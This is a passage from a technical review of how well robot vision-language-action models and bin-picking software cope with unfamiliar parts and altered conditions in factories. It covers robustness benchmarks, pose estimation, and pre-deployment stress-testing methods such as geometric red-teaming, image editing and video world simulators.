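Occlusion, in which a patch hides 10, 20 or 40% of the image, reduced success the most, with the models retaining an average of 32.7% of their normal success. They retained 39.1% with errors in the measured position of the gripper, 47.7% with a delay of one to five steps between a command and its execution, and 78.0% with extra objects in the scene, the least harmful change.

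Some models again did much worse than the averages suggest. Under motion blur, one model kept 68.6% of its normal success rate and another kept 2.3%. Adding irrelevant clauses to the instruction reduced the success of two models almost to zero, even at the mildest setting, but the other five kept about 60% or more.

The reported drops in success rate are probably too large. At the mildest setting, each of the 22 disturbances lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to between 60.5 and 76%, even image compression that a person would hardly notice. Yet the rate was 93% with five extra objects, compared with 75.5% with one. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance and interactions with particular tasks could explain such reversals, but such a uniform drop looks more like a side effect of the test set-up that lowered success in most of the disturbed runs. The ranking of the disturbances is more trustworthy,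 since occlusion at full strength lowered the success rate to 21.5%, far below the range seen at the mildest setting.

Together, the two simulation studies suggest that a glove beside a bracket would disturb a VLA much less than a glove on top of it. However, a model that has learned to disregard everything but its target may also disregard a worker's hand on the table and continue towards the target with the hand in the way. The success rate wouldn't reveal this, because an attempt counts as successful if the object ends up in the right place, whatever the arm touched on the way.

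### How far the results apply to factories

None of the three tests involved industrial work. Zhang and colleagues used a real robot with household objects, and the two LIBERO studies used simulated household tasks with known target objects. Only the real-robot test measured how VLAs perform with unfamiliar target objects, and it used just a handful.

A factory is easier for these models in some ways, because engineers can bolt the camera to a frame, shield the cell from sunlight and return the arm to the same starting pose after every cycle. These measures remove the changes that did the most damage in *LIBERO-Plus*. But people clean and adjust the cameras, and sometimes bump into them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, shifting the camera by up to 3 centimetres and turning it by up to 10 degrees reduced π0.5 to 46%. A mechanic could move a camera that much without noticing. A short test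 with known parts after every maintenance visit would catch many such cases before production restarts.

Occlusion is harder to avoid, since parts in a bin cover one another and the arm blocks the view. Precision is also a problem, because the sub-centimetre errors that spoiled grasps in the household tasks would be large in many assembly jobs.

The factory also needs far fewer failures. π0.5's 97% success rate is excellent for a simulation, but at that rate a cell that performs 300 cycles an hour would fail nine times an hour. Most of those failures would injure nobody, so the figure can't be compared directly with the limits for a safety function. But each one may leave a part on the floor or jam the machine, and bring a person into the cell to clear it. Many fatal robot accidents have happened during that kind of work.

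### The case for broader training

Supporters of VLAs expect broader training to narrow the gap. Robot data are scarce because a person has to demonstrate each movement. Google's RT-1 needed 130,000 demonstrations, which took 13 robots and 17 months to collect, and no company can record every object this way. Pictures and text from the web cover far more objects, so supporters hope a VLA can recognise a new object from that material and apply a movement it has learned with something similar. Recordings from many robots and tasks should give it more movements to use.

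The tests support part of this argument. π0 handled new objects far better than ACT, and π0.5 kept more of its success than any other model in *LIBERO-MOR*. Fei and colleagues found that varied training tended to make models more robust. According to Zhang and colleagues, RT-2, a later Google model, attempted tasks that nobody had demonstrated to it, using unfamiliar objects.

A robot can recognise an object and still fail to handle it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes unseen combinations of scenes, objects and actions as the hardest task for vision-language-action models. In the real-robot test, the gripper often reached the right object but missed it by a few millimetres, an error that training on more web pictures is unlikely to fix. When Zhang and colleagues tested π0 in simulation without further training on the tasks, it picked up single cubes in 55 to 80% of attempts but never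 stacked one on another. It picked up the blue cube about 75% of the time when that was the whole instruction, but only about 35% of the time when told to put the blue cube on the red one.

More data of the right kind might still solve some of these problems. Doubling the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 raised π0's success rate at folding the shorts from 0% to 52%, while the other three models remained at 0%. For a factory, demonstrations with its own parts may therefore help more than general training, at least for difficult movements, but they would not prepare the model for parts introduced later.

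The models in these three tests are no longer the newest. *APT* (2026), a paper on training VLAs, cites π0.7, a later model in the π series whose developers claim it has "emergent capabilities". *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a robotics model that Google announced in November 2026. Both may do better on unseen objects, but a buyer would need results on real parts, under the conditions of the planned cell, to know how much better, if at all.

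### What the models lack for industrial use

Handling new objects well is also only one of many requirements. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed 324 models that can control a robot arm. Most came from research papers, and many were VLAs. All three researchers are at the University of Wuppertal, and Kube and Hadwiger also work at Siemens. They derived 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robots. The criteria cover eleven areas, including adaptability, precision, reaction time, cost, cooperation with people, and safety. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets.

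The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, scored 0.12, meaning it met about one criterion in eight. It met 44% of the adaptability criteria, its best category, but none for precision, real-time performance, or cost and integration. Of all 324 models, about three quarters met at least one adaptability criterion, but only 11 met at least one safety criterion.

Kube and colleagues define safety as compliance with the relevant standards and safe operation under realistic uncertainty, including sensor failures and out-of-distribution inputs. The average model met 0.3% of the safety criteria, and even the 50 models with the highest total scores averaged only 1.9%. Sirius-Fleet, a system that predicts anomalies and lets people intervene when the robot is likely to fail, had the highest safety score, 22%. Only one of the 324 models met the criterion for real-time safety reactions, although about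 81% of the papers contained something relevant to it.

These scores come from reading papers, not from testing robots. Kube and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, decide whether each paper's text showed that each criterion was met, and told it to answer no when in doubt. On three papers, it agreed with an expert in 96.6% of 447 decisions but missed 22.6% of the criteria that the expert considered met. This caution does not fully explain the low scores, since the expert also found that Gemini Robotics 1.5 met only 18 of the 149 criteria and that π0 met four, none of them in safety.

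A low safety score also doesn't mean that a robot using the model is dangerous. There is little reason for a paper about gripping to describe the fence around the robot, and a separate safety function can stop the arm for a person the VLA has failed to recognise. The VLA can then remain outside the safety function, at level C of TR 5469, provided its errors cannot disable the stop. Kube and colleagues recommend this layered design, in which engineers can test the safety components independently of the model that moves the arm.

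## Finding and gripping unfamiliar parts in a bin

Most factory picking cells keep perception, planning and movement separate instead of using a VLA. Their standard job is bin picking, which means taking loose parts out of a container where they can lie in any position. The best software can now work out the position of a part it wasn't trained on almost as accurately as that of one it was, if it has a 3D model of the part. Finding the part in the image in the first place is still harder, and an accurate position doesn't guarantee a good grip.

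### The picking cycle and its hazards

Each cycle starts with a 3D camera taking a picture and measuring the distance to each point. A detector then outlines the individual parts. Any unfamiliar part it misses stays in the bin until a person reaches in for it. If it mislabels a part, every later step works with the wrong shape. Lighting and the part's surface also affect detection. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation*, describe parts that their system could hardly detect from one camera position but detected easily from others.

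Next, the software estimates each part's pose, which is three coordinates for position and three angles for orientation. Many 3D cameras project a pattern of light and calculate distances from how it falls on the surface. Polished metal reflects the pattern away, which leaves gaps or false distances. Clear plastic lets the light through, so the camera may measure the floor of the bin instead of the part. *XYZ-IBD* (2025), a collection of bin-picking images, used anti-reflection spray to label the true poses to within millimetres, but a factory can't spray every part it picks.

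The robot then needs a grip. Engineers usually define several grips for each part relative to its 3D model and store them, and the robot uses the part's estimated pose to calculate where those grips are in the bin. *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026) reports that an experienced user took 30 to 45 minutes to define the grips for one car part. If a supplier has changed the part slightly, a stored grip may land on a new hole or a thin edge. The cell stops if the bin wall or other parts block every stored grip.

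A planner computes a path that avoids the bin and the remaining parts, but it can only avoid what the camera has measured. If a clear lid or shiny surface leaves a gap in the data, the planner may treat that space as empty and move the arm into it. The collision can bend a gripper finger, break the part or crack a container of liquid.

When parts are tangled, the gripper can lift a second part along with the first. The extra part adds weight and sticks out beyond the shape the planner allowed for, so it can catch on the bin wall or fall off during the move. A part that falls from a height of one metre while the arm moves sideways at two metres per second lands about 90 centimetres further on, possibly outside the cell if the fence is low or has gaps.

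A well-designed cell checks that the gripper holds the part correctly before placing it. Without that check, the robot may press a part into a fixture the wrong way round. In *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties*, Hagelskjær (2026) writes that an ambiguous pose can damage objects and robots and lead to defective products.

### Locating a part from a 3D model

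Researchers call an object "unseen" if the software did not train on it. In most pose estimation tests, the software still receives the object's exact shape at run time. Factories often have this information because someone designed the part on a computer.

The software prepares for a new part in a step called onboarding. It might render the 3D model from many directions and store the pictures as templates. When the camera image arrives, the software compares the outlined regions with the templates to identify the part in each region and estimate roughly how it lies. A second stage refines this rough pose by rendering the model in it, comparing the result with the camera image, and adjusting the pose to reduce the difference.

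Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WAPR*, describe a recent version. For each outlined part, their fast setting starts with 12 candidate poses, made by combining four viewing directions with three rotations of the image. A network compares the rendered and real views, including their distance data, and predicts a rotation $\Delta r$ and a shift $\Delta t$. The software applies both to the current orientation $R$ and position $t$:

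$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{Rot}(\Delta r)\,R, \qquad t_{\text{new}} = t + \Delta t$$

It then renders the model again in the corrected pose. After two rounds, another network scores the candidates, and the best four go through three more rounds. The output is the pose with the highest final score.

The network learned this from about two million synthetic images of scanned objects, with the objects turned by up to 90 degrees from their true pose. It can therefore correct a poor first guess, but it still needs enough guesses to start from. On images of identical objects piled up as in a bin, the average score rose from 56.9 with four starting guesses to 70.1 with 12, but only to 72.1 with 60.

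Like the classifier that labelled a glove as a bracket, the method always picks a best candidate, even if the bin contains a different part from the one in the 3D model. Rejecting matches below a minimum score helps, but a slightly altered bracket could well score above it.

### Working without a 3D model

If no 3D model of the object exists, the software has to build one or work without one. In one approach, a person films the object while moving a camera around it or turning the object by hand, and the software reconstructs its shape. In *OV-PEAR* (2026), a camera on the robot's wrist records the unknown object from several viewpoints, and the software estimates its size, shape and pose and keeps the resulting model for later picks. The software can only guess at surfaces the camera didn't record, and a gripper finger may have to touch one of them.

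Other systems don't estimate an object's pose. Contact-GraspNet, a network that Töper and colleagues use, takes the measured 3D points and predicts where a gripper's two fingers could close. It can propose a grip on almost anything, including a glove, but it doesn't identify the object or determine which way round it is, so the robot can drop the object into a box but can't fit it into a machine in a set orientation.

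### How accurate the software is

The main comparison of these methods is BOP, a public competition in pose estimation that began in 2017. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the competition's sixth round. Methods had at most five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare for each new object. The table gives their average recall (AR), the percentage of objects whose pose was correct, averaged over several error measures and tolerances. It also includes WAPR's later scores on the same seven image collections.

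| Method | Objects | AR | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPose2023 | Seen in training | 85.6 | 2.7 |
| GenFlow (2023) | Unseen, 3D model supplied | 67.4 | 34.6 |
| FreeZeV2.1 (2024) | Unseen, 3D model supplied | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| Co-op (2024) | Unseen, 3D model supplied | 75.9 | 0.8 |
| WAPR (2026), slow setting | Unseen, 3D model supplied | 84.5 | 50.8 |
| WAPR (2026), fast setting | Unseen, 3D model supplied | 80.6 | 0.7 |

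In 2024, the best method for unseen objects came within 3.5 points of the best one for seen objects, and WAPR has since reduced the gap to 1.1 points. A method that takes 50 seconds per image is still too slow for a cell that picks a part every 12 seconds.

Detection of unseen objects lagged much further behind. The best 2024 method for outlining them, MUSE, scored 52.0 in average precision (AP), a measure that also penalises false detections, compared with 79.8 for the best method for seen objects. Nguyen and colleagues call detection the main bottleneck, because the pose methods all start from detected regions.

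The results of *WAPR* partly qualify this. In its slow setting, it reached 82.4 AR even with detections from CNOS, an older detector with an AP of only 42.8. It tried every combination of outlined region, object type and candidate pose, which took 43 seconds per image. Extra computing can therefore make up for many doubtful detections, but not for a part that the detector failed to outline.

These averages also overstate how well the methods would work in a factory, because they include household objects. WAPR's slow setting scored 91.5 AR on a collection of household items but 79.8 on ITODD, a collection of industrial parts. The AR figures come from a task in which the software also receives a list of the objects visible in each image. Without the list, FreeZeV2.1 still scored 82.3 AP, so the best method did not need it to score well. Filming an object instead of supplying a 3D model remains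 less well tested, and nobody entered the 2024 track for estimating poses that way.

For its next round, BOP (2025) added three datasets made for robotic bin picking, with cluttered industrial parts and several camera views of each scene. One of them, *XYZ-IBD*, reports that leading methods did significantly worse on it than on household benchmarks. On the BOP leaderboard for seen industrial parts, a method using several views reached 84.1 AP but took 375 seconds per image, while a single-view method reached 70.2 AP and took 0.9 seconds per image. On another BOP leaderboard, for outlining unseen industrial parts, an entry from November 2025 scored 57.9 AP. According to the associated workshop, R6D (2026), the 2026 challenge turned to finding objects from a description in words.

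### Accuracy scores and real picks

A separate competition in 2025, the Perception Challenge for Bin-Picking, ended with tests on a real robot. OpenCV quotes a manager at Intrinsic, one of the organisers, as saying that more than 450 teams took part. Huang and colleagues won first and third place with two systems. Both used pose estimators made for unseen objects, but the team trained a separate detector for each part.

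In the second phase, which used ten new industrial parts, the system that later finished third scored 0.54 and the eventual winner scored 0.31. The score averaged precision over ten tolerances from 2 to 20 millimetres. Their order reversed when the robot had to find, grip and place real parts. Huang and colleagues explain that the winning system combined several camera views and missed fewer parts, and that the real task did not require such exact poses. The organisers published only the rankings from the robot tests, so the winner's success rate is unknown. Huang and colleagues say that their own systems are still too inaccurate and slow for practical industrial use.

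Training on the parts themselves didn't necessarily help either. In the first phase, a method the team had trained on synthetic images of the parts scored 0.309, while the two estimators with no such training scored 0.581 and 0.568. The team blames the difference between rendered and real images. So a part can be in the training data and still be unfamiliar, because the rendering didn't reproduce how light reflects off the real metal.

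### How a five-degree error causes a collision

Suppose a steel shaft 200 millimetres long and 20 millimetres thick lies flat in a bin. Other parts cover its middle, so the robot has to grip it 80 millimetres from the centre. The gripper opens to 30 millimetres, which leaves 5 millimetres free on each side. The software locates the centre exactly but misjudges the shaft's direction by an angle $\theta$. At the grip point, the shaft is then off to one side by

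$$d = 80 \text{ mm} \times \sin\theta$$

An error of 3 degrees gives an offset of 4.2 millimetres. Both fingers still fit around the shaft, but one touches it first and pushes it sideways. If neighbouring parts hold the shaft in place, the fingers may close on it at an angle. The shaft weighs about half a kilogram and its centre of gravity is 80 millimetres from the grip, so its weight exerts a torque of about 0.4 newton metres. A crooked grip may not resist this torque, in which case the long end swings down and can hit the bin or pull the shaft out of the fingers.

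An error of 5 degrees puts one finger 7 millimetres off, so it comes down on the shaft instead of beside it. If the arm descends at 250 millimetres per second and takes a tenth of a second to detect the contact and stop, it travels up to 25 millimetres further. That can bend the finger or drive the shaft into whatever lies below.

The same 5-degree error would be almost harmless if the robot could grip the shaft in the middle, where the sideways offset is zero. An accuracy score doesn't take the grip point into account. The ends of the shaft are off by just under 9 millimetres, so the bin-picking challenge would count the pose as correct at six of its ten tolerances.

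### Keeping several possible poses

Some errors arise because the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the part's pose. If a shaft has a flat surface at one end and that surface faces down, the shaft may look the same whichever way it points. Most pose estimators still return a single pose. Hagelskjær, at the University of Southern Denmark, instead calculates a probability for each angle around the part's long axis and for each of the two directions the part could point.

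If the distribution is too spread out, the robot doesn't insert the part. It takes another picture from a second position, tilted by 30 degrees, and multiplies the two distributions:

$$p(\theta \mid I_1, I_2) \propto p(\theta \mid I_1)\;p(\theta \mid I_2)$$

Here $\theta$ is the pose and $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two images. Suppose the first image makes one direction 60% likely and the second makes it 90% likely. The products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for that direction and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the other, so the combined probability is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If glare causes the same error in both, two wrong estimates of 80% combine into a wrong estimate of 94%.

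If the second view is still inconclusive, the robot drops the part into an empty tray and starts again there. The part lies flat with no other parts touching it, which makes it easier to turn over and grip precisely.

Even when the pose is correct, the part can shift as the fingers close, often because the fingers have pushed neighbouring parts. After gripping a part from the bin, the robot therefore holds it in front of a lit background, where an overhead camera photographs it. If its outline differs from the expected one, the robot moves the part to the tray. Hagelskjær doesn't use this image to correct the insertion, partly because a path computed on the spot could make the robot move unexpectedly.

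He tested the additions until each version had made 40 successful insertions.

| Version | Successful insertions | Grips per insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Pose distribution only | 89% | 2.5 |
| With check in the gripper | 100% | 2.8 |
| With tray | 100% | 2.25 |
| With tray and second view | 100% | 2.05 |
| With all three | 100% | 1.91 |

The gripper check alone eliminated the failed insertions but required extra grips, because the robot had to put rejected parts back and try again. Forty insertions without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. Hagelskjær also ran ten picks each with a pulley and a drive shaft. Teams at a 2018 robot competition had placed the pulley correctly in only 1.6% of attempts and the shaft in 10%. All 20 picks succeeded, averaging 2.2 grips for the pulley and 3.3 for the shaft.

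The distribution covers only the poses of one known part, so it can't show that the object is a glove. The gripper check is more useful here because a glove's outline would hardly match the part's.

### Learning from failed grips

Töper and colleagues, some of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, tried to keep cells from stopping before the bin is empty. Their system normally uses stored grips and has three fallbacks. If the part's pose is reliable but no stored grip is free, Contact-GraspNet proposes a new one. If the pose is doubtful, the network proposes a grip anywhere on the outlined part. If the detector finds nothing, the network proposes a grip on whatever is left in the bin.

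After each attempt, the gripper measures how far its fingers have closed, which reveals whether they hold something. The system records the result for that grip and calculates an upper limit for its true success rate:

$$p_o = \frac{1}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\left(\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $\hat{p}$ is the share that succeeded and $z$ is 1.96. After one failure in one attempt, the limit is 79%, and after two failures in two attempts it is 66%. The system blocks any grip whose limit is below 75%, so it can try a new grip again after one failure but not after two in a row. Among the remaining grips, it prefers those that have never failed, starting with the ones that have succeeded most often.

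The researchers filled bins with 50 identical car parts and tested three kinds of part.

| Method | Parts removed | Successful grips |
|---|---|---|
| Stored grips only | 50.9% | 99.1% |
| Contact-GraspNet only | 100% | 45.6% |
| Combined, starting with stored grips | 100% | 84 to 92%, depending on the part |

With stored grips alone, the robot almost never failed, but it stopped with about half of the parts still in the bins. The combined system emptied every bin but had more failed grips, roughly 100 for 750 parts. A failed grip can push a gripper finger into a part or drop the part, but fewer people have to reach into the cell when the robot empties the bins itself.

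Unfamiliarity was a minor issue in this test because the detector had trained on synthetic images of the same three parts. In the 15 bins that the combined system emptied with stored grips, it used a fallback to get past 22 dead ends. In 18 of those dead ends, the system had a reliable pose but no free grip. Töper and colleagues expect the fallbacks to be useful for software that hasn't trained on the parts, but they haven't tested this.

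The last fallback assumes that everything in the bin is the right part, so it would be risky with foreign objects. Töper and colleagues advise skipping it where foreign objects are likely. The finger measurement also failed to detect when the robot had picked up two tangled parts, and someone had to put them back by hand.

### Handing the part to a person

A cell can also stop trying to pick a part and leave it to a person. This limits risky attempts, but it can bring the person close to the robot. If the robot is already holding a doubtful part, it can put the part in a tray that staff can reach from outside the fence. A part it can't grip stays in the bin, so unless a conveyor moves the whole bin to a manual station, someone has to enter the cell, which is when many of the recorded accidents happened. For some problems, a worker at a screen could mark a suitable grip in the camera image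 without going near the robot.

How often the robot asks for help depends on how many failed grips it is allowed. Suppose it asks after three in a row. With Contact-GraspNet alone, only 30% of grips succeeded on the most awkward of the three car parts. If attempts were independent, the robot would fail three times in a row on about 35% of these parts, which is over 100 requests an hour at 300 parts an hour. With the combined system, 84% of grips on the same part succeeded, so the share would drop to about 0.4%, or little more than one request an hour. The real number would probably be higher, because whatever made the first grip fail, such as a reflection or a tangled neighbouring part, is often still there for the next two.

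## Searching for failures before deployment

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from its training data. They might collect 10,000 images of a bin, train on 8,000 and count the errors on the other 2,000. Such a test shows whether the model has learned more than the images used in training. But both sets come from the same bin, camera and weeks of production. If no glove fell into the bin during those weeks, neither set contains one.

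The success rate in operation is a mixture of two rates:

$$R = (1-q)\,R_{\text{familiar}} + q\,R_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of unfamiliar cases. In the test set $q$ is close to zero, so the test measures only the first rate. Suppose a picking cell succeeds with 99% of familiar parts and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and one part in a hundred is unfamiliar. Its overall success rate is 98.2%, close to 99%, but at 300 parts an hour the robot mishandles two or three unfamiliar ones every hour.

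Testers therefore have to produce unfamiliar cases on purpose. They can alter a simulated scene, edit real camera images, or use a video model to generate what the robot's cameras would show.

### Changing one factor at a time in simulation

In a simulation, testers can change the lighting and leave everything else alone, so they know what caused any drop in success. *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-MOR* used this method but had no real robot to compare with. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison with a real robot.

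Their benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms, such as stacking cubes and plugging in a charger. The changes affect colours, textures, lighting, camera position, object size, starting positions and the instruction. For the comparison, the researchers rebuilt five of the tasks in a laboratory and trained a version of ACT on 60 real demonstrations of each. They tested it 20 times on each task under normal conditions and under each of six altered ones, for a total of 700 attempts.

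The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones ($R^2 = 0.49$). The best-fitting line was

$$SR_{\text{sim}} = 0.86\,SR_{\text{real}} + 15.1$$

with both rates in percent. On that line, a task that succeeds 80% of the time on the real robot scores 84% in simulation, and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 32%. The simulation was thus most optimistic where the robot did worst, although part of this pattern may be chance, because 20 attempts give only a rough estimate of the real rate. Relative losses matched better. After the researchers divided each rate by the rate under normal conditions, simulation and hardware differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

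The hardware attempts did not include a moved camera or random starting positions, two of the most damaging changes in simulation. Morgan and colleagues also note that their simulator handles only rigid objects and doesn't capture uncertain friction or force feedback. It is therefore more useful for testing whether a robot reaches for the right part than whether the part slips from its fingers.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two factors change at once, such as a dark part under dim light. The benchmark's 14 visual and physical factors form 91 pairs. The benchmark has a condition that changes everything together, but a failure there doesn't show which combination caused it.

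### Searching for a part shape that fails

Software can also search for changes that cause failures instead of working through a fixed list. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with object shapes. The program takes a 3D model, moves a few points on its surface and bends the rest to fit. A simulated robot then attempts the task with the altered object from various starting positions. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and repeats the cycle with them.

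One of the systems they tested was Contact-GraspNet, the network that proposed grips in the bin-picking tests by Töper and colleagues. The altered shapes reduced the network's success rate by an average of 76% across 22 household objects, or 58% when the program could make only small changes. The researchers then 3D-printed some of the shapes to test with a real robot. Success fell from 80% to 30% with a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with a screwdriver, in 20 attempts with each altered object.

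They also tested a model that inserts a USB plug. It succeeded in 90% of attempts with the original plug, but in only 22.5% and 55% with two altered ones. This model used position data instead of camera images, so its failures are not perception errors. The bottle and screwdriver tests are closer to what happens when a supplier slightly changes a bracket, except that a supplier doesn't choose the change that will do the most harm.

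### Editing real camera images

Simulated images look different from real ones, and building a realistic simulation of a new cell can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) starts from real images instead. Its system, RoboART, predicts how often a robot will fail in changed surroundings before anyone runs the robot there. "Red teaming" was originally a military term for having a team play the enemy to find a plan's weak points.

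The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used a robot arm that picks objects off a table, with one camera overhead and another on the wrist. They trained two control models with different designs on more than 3,000 demonstrations with blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit on a pink mat. Under these normal conditions, both models succeeded in about 65% of attempts.

RoboART takes images from the start of normal attempts and gives them to an image-editing model with a written instruction, for example to add a black rubbish bin at the edge of the mat without covering any objects. The editing model produces four versions, and a vision-language model picks the one that best matches the instruction or rejects all four. The researchers made 100 edited images for each of twelve changes: three light colours, three mat colours, four added objects, a person close to the table,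 and a different table height, which they simulated by zooming in on the table.

The second step estimates how unfamiliar each edited image is to the control model. Before computing a movement, the control model converts its input into a long list of numbers, $\phi(o)$. RoboART compares this list with the lists for normal training images $o_i$:

$$s(o) = \min_i \left( 1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert} \right)$$

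The score is zero if the list points in the same direction as the list for some normal image, and it rises as the directions diverge. In the tests, the researchers averaged over the five or ten most similar images instead of using only the closest. The score depends on the control model's numbers, so an edit that looks drastic to a person can score low if it hardly changes them.

RoboART then sets a threshold above which an image counts as anomalous, chosen so that the share of anomalies among normal images equals the known failure rate. For a control model that succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of normal images count as anomalous. The predicted success rate under a change is one minus the share of edited images that count as anomalous. If 90 of the 100 images with a different table height do, the predicted success rate is 10%.

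No theory guarantees that this works. The anomaly rate matches the failure rate under normal conditions only because the researchers chose the threshold to make them match, and the images above the threshold may not be the ones on which the robot fails. Researchers have to test by experiment whether the match holds under other conditions.

### How the predictions compared with the robot

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 attempts on the real robot, with at least 20 for each combination of change and control model. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one control model and 19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the twelve changes from most to least harmful was also roughly right, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

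Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would reduce success far more, which would have been hard to guess.

Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 19 points as roughly within the noise of 20 attempts, which seems generous. If the predictions were perfect, chance would produce an average difference of about 10 points at most. The first control model's error is that small, but the second's is nearly twice as large, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

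More of the error seems to come from inferring failed grips from unusual images than from the editing. When the researchers computed the score from real images of the changed scenes, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better than with edited images. However, they had only about 20 real images per change, which made those predictions noisier.

RoboART also can't predict the effect of anything the camera doesn't show. A casting with a thicker wall may look the same from above but be too heavy for the usual grip. Edits to the lighting left the shadows unchanged. RoboART also edited the two camera views separately, so an added object could have a different shape in each.

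To test whether the predictions could guide retraining, the researchers chose blue light, a blue mat and the altered table height, the three changes with the worst forecasts for one control model. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations under each, which took roughly an hour per change, and continued training on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data. Success rose two- to sevenfold under these three conditions, and two- to fivefold with the other colours of light and mat, for which they had collected no new data.

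A success rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts at 14% or less, so the largest gains came where the robot had almost always failed. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on the same number of extra demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions. It therefore shows that the new data helped, but not how much of the gain came from using predictions to choose the conditions.

### Testing inside a generated video

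RoboART scores only the first images of an attempt, so it can't show what the robot would do next. A learned video simulator, often called a world model, can show this by taking the current camera images and the robot's planned movement and generating the images that should follow. The control model receives these images in place of real ones and plans its next movement, and the cycle repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, describes a simulator of this kind. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings to produce matching views from four cameras. They tested eight versions of a VLA on a two-armed robot with five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box. Each generated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The team compared the results with more than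 1,600 real attempts.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately under normal conditions, although it underestimated their success rates. For tests under unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image-editing model to change the first picture, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. Adding soft toys reduced success the least, placing a coloured cloth behind the objects reduced it more, and changing the target object to a new one reduced it the most. Tests on the real robot showed the same general order. In the generated videos, many failures with new objects happened because the robot went for a familiar object instead, such as a banana when it was told to pick up a pink brush.

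In the simulator, the team could test situations that would be dangerous to stage. They used a language model to filter a set of invented scenes, keeping those with a hazard the robot could recognise only by combining the image with the instruction. In one scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When the team recreated both scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

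These are examples, and the paper doesn't report a failure rate, how many scenes the team tried, or how often a predicted danger failed to appear on the real robot. The simulator also modeled contact with small objects poorly. In one video, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

### Simulators that show failed grips as successes

Veo underestimated success rates, but other video models tend to overestimate them, which is worse for safety because it hides failures. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared several video simulators with a real robot on tasks such as putting a banana in a basket. The competing simulators often overestimated success, particularly where failure depended on contact. *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a physics simulation as its reference, found that other video models showed failed grips as succeeding. The best-fit line through their results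 would give a control model that never succeeded a score of 8.7%.

One likely reason is that robot recordings mostly show people demonstrating a task correctly, so a video model has few examples of a part slipping. *ProWorld* (2026) addresses this by adding failed attempts to the training data.

Developers often judge these simulators by the correlation between predicted and real success rates. The correlation was 0.88 for 18 control models in *PlayWorld* (2026) and 0.98 for six in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). A high correlation makes a simulator useful for choosing the better of two control models. But it doesn't show that the predicted failure rate is right, because adding 20 percentage points to every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

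The video model can also receive unfamiliar inputs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar control models may inaccurately evaluate a control model that moves the robot into new situations. The same could happen with an industrial part unlike anything in the simulator's training videos, which is the kind of part a factory would want to test.

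### Successful attempts that get rougher

All these tests count successes, but a successful attempt can include dangerous movements. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) ran three VLAs on the LIBERO tasks and the altered versions from *LIBERO-Plus*, and measured how the simulated robot moved in successful attempts only. In one attempt that the benchmark counted as a success, with the camera shifted, the robot dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate.

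One of their measures is jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. They calculated it from four successive positions $x$ of the gripper, recorded every $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds:

$$\text{jerk} = \left\lVert \frac{x_{t+3} - 3x_{t+2} + 3x_{t+1} - x_t}{(\Delta t)^3} \right\rVert$$

If the gripper moves 1 centimetre per step, its positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the jerk is zero. If it pauses for one step, they are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the jerk is 20 metres per second cubed. High jerk strains the arm and could loosen a part from a weak grip.

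The table compares two of the VLAs on one group of tasks after the camera had moved. The changes are relative to successful attempts under normal conditions.

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with moved camera | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration of successful attempts | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Total opening and closing of the gripper | +37.8% | +2.5% |

The two models have almost equal success rates. But π0.5's successful attempts had become slower and rougher, and the gripper opened and closed much more, which may mean that the robot often had to grip again. Across all models and conditions, larger losses in success tended to accompany larger changes in movement, but the correlations were only moderate, at 0.56 for gripper movement and 0.43 for average jerk.

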